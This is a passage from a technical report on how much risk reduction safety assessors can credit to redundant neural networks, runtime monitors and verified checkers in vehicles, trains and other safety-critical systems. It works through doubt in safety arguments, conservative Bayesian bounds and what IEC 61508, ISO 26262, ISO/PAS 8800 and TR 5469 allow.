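For a second neural network, p_B is practically 1, because engineers expect it to miss some obstacles and a single miss in testing proves that it is imperfect. The bound is then just p_A, which gives no credit for the second network. The second network may still reduce risk, but that reduction has to be demonstrated by testing both networks together.

A simple checker can qualify, but only for hazards that it is able to detect. The proof for the lidar program in Perception Simplex, for example, does not cover every obstacle. Suppose that 90% of the network's misses involve obstacles covered by the checker's proof, and that there is a 1% chance that the checker is imperfect for those. The share of misses that could still cause harm is at most:

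0.10 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 10.9%

The factor drops from 100 to about 9, and nearly all of the remaining risk comes from obstacles outside the proof. Even a checker that covered every obstacle would not be enough for the freight train. For it to provide the whole factor of 33,000 this way, its chance of being imperfect would have to be below 1 in 33,000. A record of similar checkers could not support a claim nearly that strong.

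### Doubt about the safety argument

Any safety argument may be wrong, and a shared mistake is one way this can happen. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, observes that expensive analyses supporting very low accident probabilities often turn out to be wrong, and he does not blame dishonesty. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, ask how an assessor should allow for the possibility that a safety argument is wrong.

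Suppose an argument supports an accident probability of 10⁻⁶ per mission, and the assessor is 90% confident in it. If the argument is wrong, nothing rules out an accident on every mission. Bishop and colleagues calculate the probability that the assessor should then use:

0.9 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.1

The 10% doubt accounts for nearly all of the result. Halving the claimed probability to 5 × 10⁻⁷ would barely change it, while raising the confidence from 90% to 99% would reduce it to about 0.01.

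An accident on every mission becomes implausible once the system has completed a few missions safely. Conservative Bayesian inference uses this experience. In ordinary Bayesian inference, an assessor starts with a probability for every possible failure rate and updates these probabilities as evidence arrives, but few assessors can justify such a detailed starting point. In the conservative method, they state only what they can justify, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is at most 10⁻⁶, and calculate with the most pessimistic beliefs that fit this statement.

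After n missions without an accident, the most pessimistic choice is to assume that, if the argument is wrong, the system fails about once in n missions. A system that failed much more often would probably have failed already, and one that failed much less often would add little risk. For 90% confidence in 10⁻⁶, this gives approximately:

probability of an accident on the next mission ≤ 10⁻⁶ + 0.04 ÷ n

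| Missions without an accident | Bound for the next mission |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1,000 | 4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 100,000 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ |

The bound approaches the original claim but never falls below it. A few hundred safe missions remove most of the extreme risk, but it takes tens of thousands to bring the bound close to 10⁻⁶.

The freight train shows how much the starting confidence matters. Its target allows the three detection modules to miss the same obstacle in about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ of demanding situations. The calculation that assumes independence predicts 4 × 10⁻⁹. The number of situations without a joint miss that would bring the bound down to the target depends on how far the assessor trusts that prediction:

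| Confidence in the prediction | Situations needed without a joint miss |
|---|---|
| 50% | about 230,000 |
| 90% | about 33,000 |
| 99% | about 3,100 |

A test that starts with no confidence requires 2.5 million situations. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because that test supports an upper limit at 95% confidence, whereas the conservative bound is an average over the assessor's doubt. Most of the reduction in testing still comes from the confidence the assessor starts with, which would be hard to defend here because the prediction requires six channels to share almost none of their misses, far fewer than different networks have shared in experiments. An assessor could more easily have 90% confidence in a short checker program with a machine-checked proof.

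Bishop and colleagues recommend studying past safety claims to learn how often each kind proves wrong. Adelard's route map for the UK nuclear regulator also lists the effect of doubt on claimed dependability as a research topic, citing a 2025 paper by the same three researchers, *Doubt in Safety Claims is Inevitable*. Adelard raises the topic in connection with ALARP, the British principle that operators must make risks as low as reasonably practicable.

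### What the standards allow

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report usually called TR 5469, notes that mature functional-safety standards do not deal with AI and that some forbid it. The main documents differ in the kind of credit they offer for redundancy, monitors and added layers:

| Document | Status | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Standard | Numerical for random hardware faults; at most one level for independent elements against systematic faults |
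| ISO 26262 (road vehicles) | Standard | Qualitative: less strict development of each redundant part |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (AI in road vehicles) | Publicly available specification | Depends on the developer's assurance argument |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Technical report, without requirements | Qualitative risk classes |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Draft | None yet |
| Civil aviation practice | Established practice for software | Qualitative: a lower assurance level for a monitored part |

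#### IEC 61508

IEC 61508 gives redundancy much less credit against systematic faults than against random hardware faults. If two elements each meet the systematic requirements for SIL 2 and are sufficiently independent, engineers may treat the pair as suitable for SIL 3, but they can gain only one level this way. A neural network used as one of the elements cannot easily meet those requirements, because they were designed for software that people write from a specification.

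Under IEC 61511, the version of the standard for the process industries, engineers can claim a risk-reduction factor of no more than 10 for a control system that was not developed as a safety system. The same limit is a sensible ceiling for a self-monitor that is itself hard to assure, although the rule was not designed for neural networks.

#### Road vehicles

ISO 26262 grades safety requirements by automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the strictest. *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (2026) describes ASIL decomposition, in which developers meet a strict requirement with redundant and diverse parts that each have a lower level. For an ASIL D requirement, the standard allows three combinations:

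- One part at D and the other with no ASIL
- One part at C and the other at A
- Both parts at B

Decomposition requires the parts to be sufficiently independent. It lets developers build each part with less rigour, but it doesn't relax the numerical targets for random hardware failures, so it is not a risk-reduction factor.

A network's misses also fit poorly into this scheme. A detector can miss a pedestrian without anything being broken. ISO 21448, the standard for hazards of this kind, calls such a weakness a functional insufficiency and keeps it separate from the faults in ISO 26262. According to the *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, ISO 21448 suggests that developers of highly automated vehicles divide a numerical risk target for the whole vehicle among its components, but is vague about how. To do this, a developer would need to know how much risk reduction to credit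 to each control.

ISO/PAS 8800 supplements both standards. Developers use it to assign AI-related safety requirements to the part of the vehicle that contains the AI (*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, 2025). The final draft of ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) covers architectural measures and the roles of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments, and calls for developers to evaluate the assurance argument as a whole. ISO/IEC/ITU's *ISO IEC ITU coordination* (2026) lists February 2026 proposals for separate parts on concepts and general requirements, so a new edition may follow.

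#### TR 5469 and its successor

TR 5469 sorts AI by how a safety system uses it. At level A, the AI operates inside the safety system. At level B, engineers use it only during development. At level C, the AI is outside the safety function but can affect that function indirectly, and at level D it has no effect on the safety function. The report also sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review class I technology fully under existing standards, class II only partly, and class III not at all.

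Level C includes AI that clearly further reduces risk but whose failure is not critical to keeping the risk acceptable. A monitor at this level can make a machine safer in practice, but the safety case must hold without it. Level C is therefore close to a formal category for useful controls whose risk reduction can't be claimed in the safety case.

*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) applies the scheme to ships that take on hydrogen fuel. An ensemble of small networks estimates the size of a leak, and a second model predicts how the gas will spread, with a margin of uncertainty. Operators can then act before the gas reaches a flammable concentration. If it does, a conventional emergency shutdown system closes the valves, whatever the AI predicts. The design also includes input checks, a monitor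 and a human supervisor, but the safety argument relies on the shutdown system alone.

Flehmig and colleagues classify their AI as level D. This is questionable, because the AI is meant to help operators avoid emergency shutdowns, and TR 5469 gives AI that changes the demand rate on a safety system as an example of level C. Wrong forecasts could lead operators to wait, so that the shutdown system has to act more often. Choosing level C, the more cautious classification, would not invalidate their design, but they would need to include wrong forecasts when they estimate the demand rate.

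The technical specification TS 22440, which will succeed TR 5469, will go further. Part 1 contains requirements for use alongside existing functional-safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page of DIN, the German standards body. Part 2 provides guidance, and a joint group of AI and functional-safety experts is writing the series, according to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*. Part 3 will contain examples. The comment period for its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC. Until the series is final, developers cannot cite it as an agreed basis for claiming risk reduction.

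#### Aviation and nuclear power

Fenn and colleagues discuss putting a level A monitor around a level C network in civil aviation. The credit for the monitor is that the network can meet a less strict level, not a numerical reduction in risk. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency requires evidence from the whole design domain for approval, but this requirement gives no fixed credit for an added control.

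How much risk reduction can be claimed is still an open question in the nuclear industry. Adelard's route map of March 2026 lists "how much risk reduction can be achieved" as a research topic for architectures in which monitors and guards can keep AI within acceptable limits. Adelard judges that AI standards are not yet mature enough to provide a solid basis for assessment, and that the industry is in the early stages of the first of three research phases. It expects regulators to accept the first AI components for low-integrity uses during the second phase, which runs from one to five years.

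An operator can still propose a figure, but there is no agreed value yet to support it. An operator who claims a risk reduction factor of 100 for a monitor has to justify the whole factor with evidence from that particular system.

### Credits that developers claim

Some proposals claim more credit than the rules allow. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) describes an automatically generated monitor for AI components in cars. It proposes combining a hard-to-verify component responsible for an ASIL D function with a verified safe state and a monitor verified to a lower level, such as ASIL B. The paper calls this a defensible path to certification. Under the decomposition rules, however, an ASIL B monitor is enough only if the AI component also reaches ASIL B. If nobody can verify the AI to any level, the monitor has to reach ASIL D by itself.

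Some developers of automated cars multiply the failure intervals of redundant subsystems. If a camera system and a separate system of radar and laser scanners each average 10,000 hours between dangerous misses, these developers would claim 100 million hours for the pair.

The units reveal that something is missing, because hours multiplied by hours do not give hours. The calculation also needs the length of each miss. If the two systems fail independently and each miss lasts t hours, the average time between overlapping misses is:

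T₁ × T₂ ÷ (2t)

For misses that last one second, this is about 180 billion hours, so the simple product would be too cautious if the systems failed independently.

Shared misses have a much larger effect in the other direction. If 5% of the camera system's misses also defeat the other system, the pair fails once every 200,000 hours (10,000 ÷ 0.05), 500 times as often as the developer claims. The pair can reach the claimed 100 million hours only if at most 1 in 10,000 of the camera system's misses also defeats the other system.

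The developer might hope to avoid a long test of the complete car by testing the subsystems separately. The calculation shows why this does not work:

- Direct test: showing that the pair fails less than once in 100 million hours takes about 300 million hours without a joint failure.
- Test of shared misses: showing that the systems share less than 1 miss in 10,000 takes about 30,000 misses by one system, none of them shared. At one miss per 10,000 hours, this also takes 300 million hours.

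Multiplication saves testing only if the developer assumes the independence that the test was supposed to establish.

A developer can make a more modest claim with much less testing. Suppose the camera system misses 299 obstacles in tests, and the other system detects them all. This supports the claim that the second system misses less than 1% of the obstacles the camera system misses, and therefore that adding it reduces missed obstacles by a factor of 100. At the camera system's normal miss rate, collecting 299 misses would take about 3 million hours of driving. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive 10 hours a day could log those hours in about 10 months. The claim is still valid only for the software versions and driving conditions in the test.

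### Defensible credit for each control

The table compares the risk reduction designers might expect with the reduction found in experiments. The credits are judgements based on the evidence, because the standards do not prescribe values for these controls. "None" means a risk-reduction factor of 1.

| Control | Reduction under independence | Reduction measured | Credit defensible now | Evidence that would raise it |
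|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five different object detectors, if one detection is enough | About 700 | 4.4 in a driving simulator | None without a joint test; with one, the lower limit that it supports | Joint tests on real obstacles, with separate results for fog, darkness and partly hidden objects |
| Self-monitor | 20 for 95% coverage, if errors in service are as easy to detect as those in the test | About 4 to 7, with weak classifiers or altered images | The lower limit from a test on the installed network's own errors, up to 10 | More errors from service conditions, especially confident ones |
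| Independent checker that brakes for obstacles | About 4, if coverage stayed the same as the network learned | 2.2 to 2.5 with the most trained network | The lower limit from a test with the installed network; up to 100 for hazards covered by a proof, if the assessor accepts a 1% chance of imperfection | A machine-checked proof, tests of the sensors and brakes, and a record of similar checkers |
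| Confirmation of a sign in 6 of 12 images | About 2,000 | No measurement | None | Tests that count separate signs, not separate images |
| Activation clipping | Not applicable | 2.8 to 51 for single bit flips | The measured factor for the tested hardware faults; none for the network's wrong answers | Tests with faults in several bits, in memory and in the last layer |
| Final output limit | Not applicable | A proof covers every command outside the limits | Full credit for those commands; none for wrong commands within the limits | Proof of the installed code and protection against hardware faults |
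| Projection or barrier layer | Not applicable | No violations in four simulated tasks with a projection layer | Full credit only where engineers have verified the physical model and the measurements it uses | Tests of the real machine in the worst permitted conditions, such as slippery rails |
| Exception table | Not applicable | No disagreements with the original table at any listed input | Full credit for agreement at those inputs; none for errors in the original table | Proof for the states between grid points and simulated encounters that test the original table |
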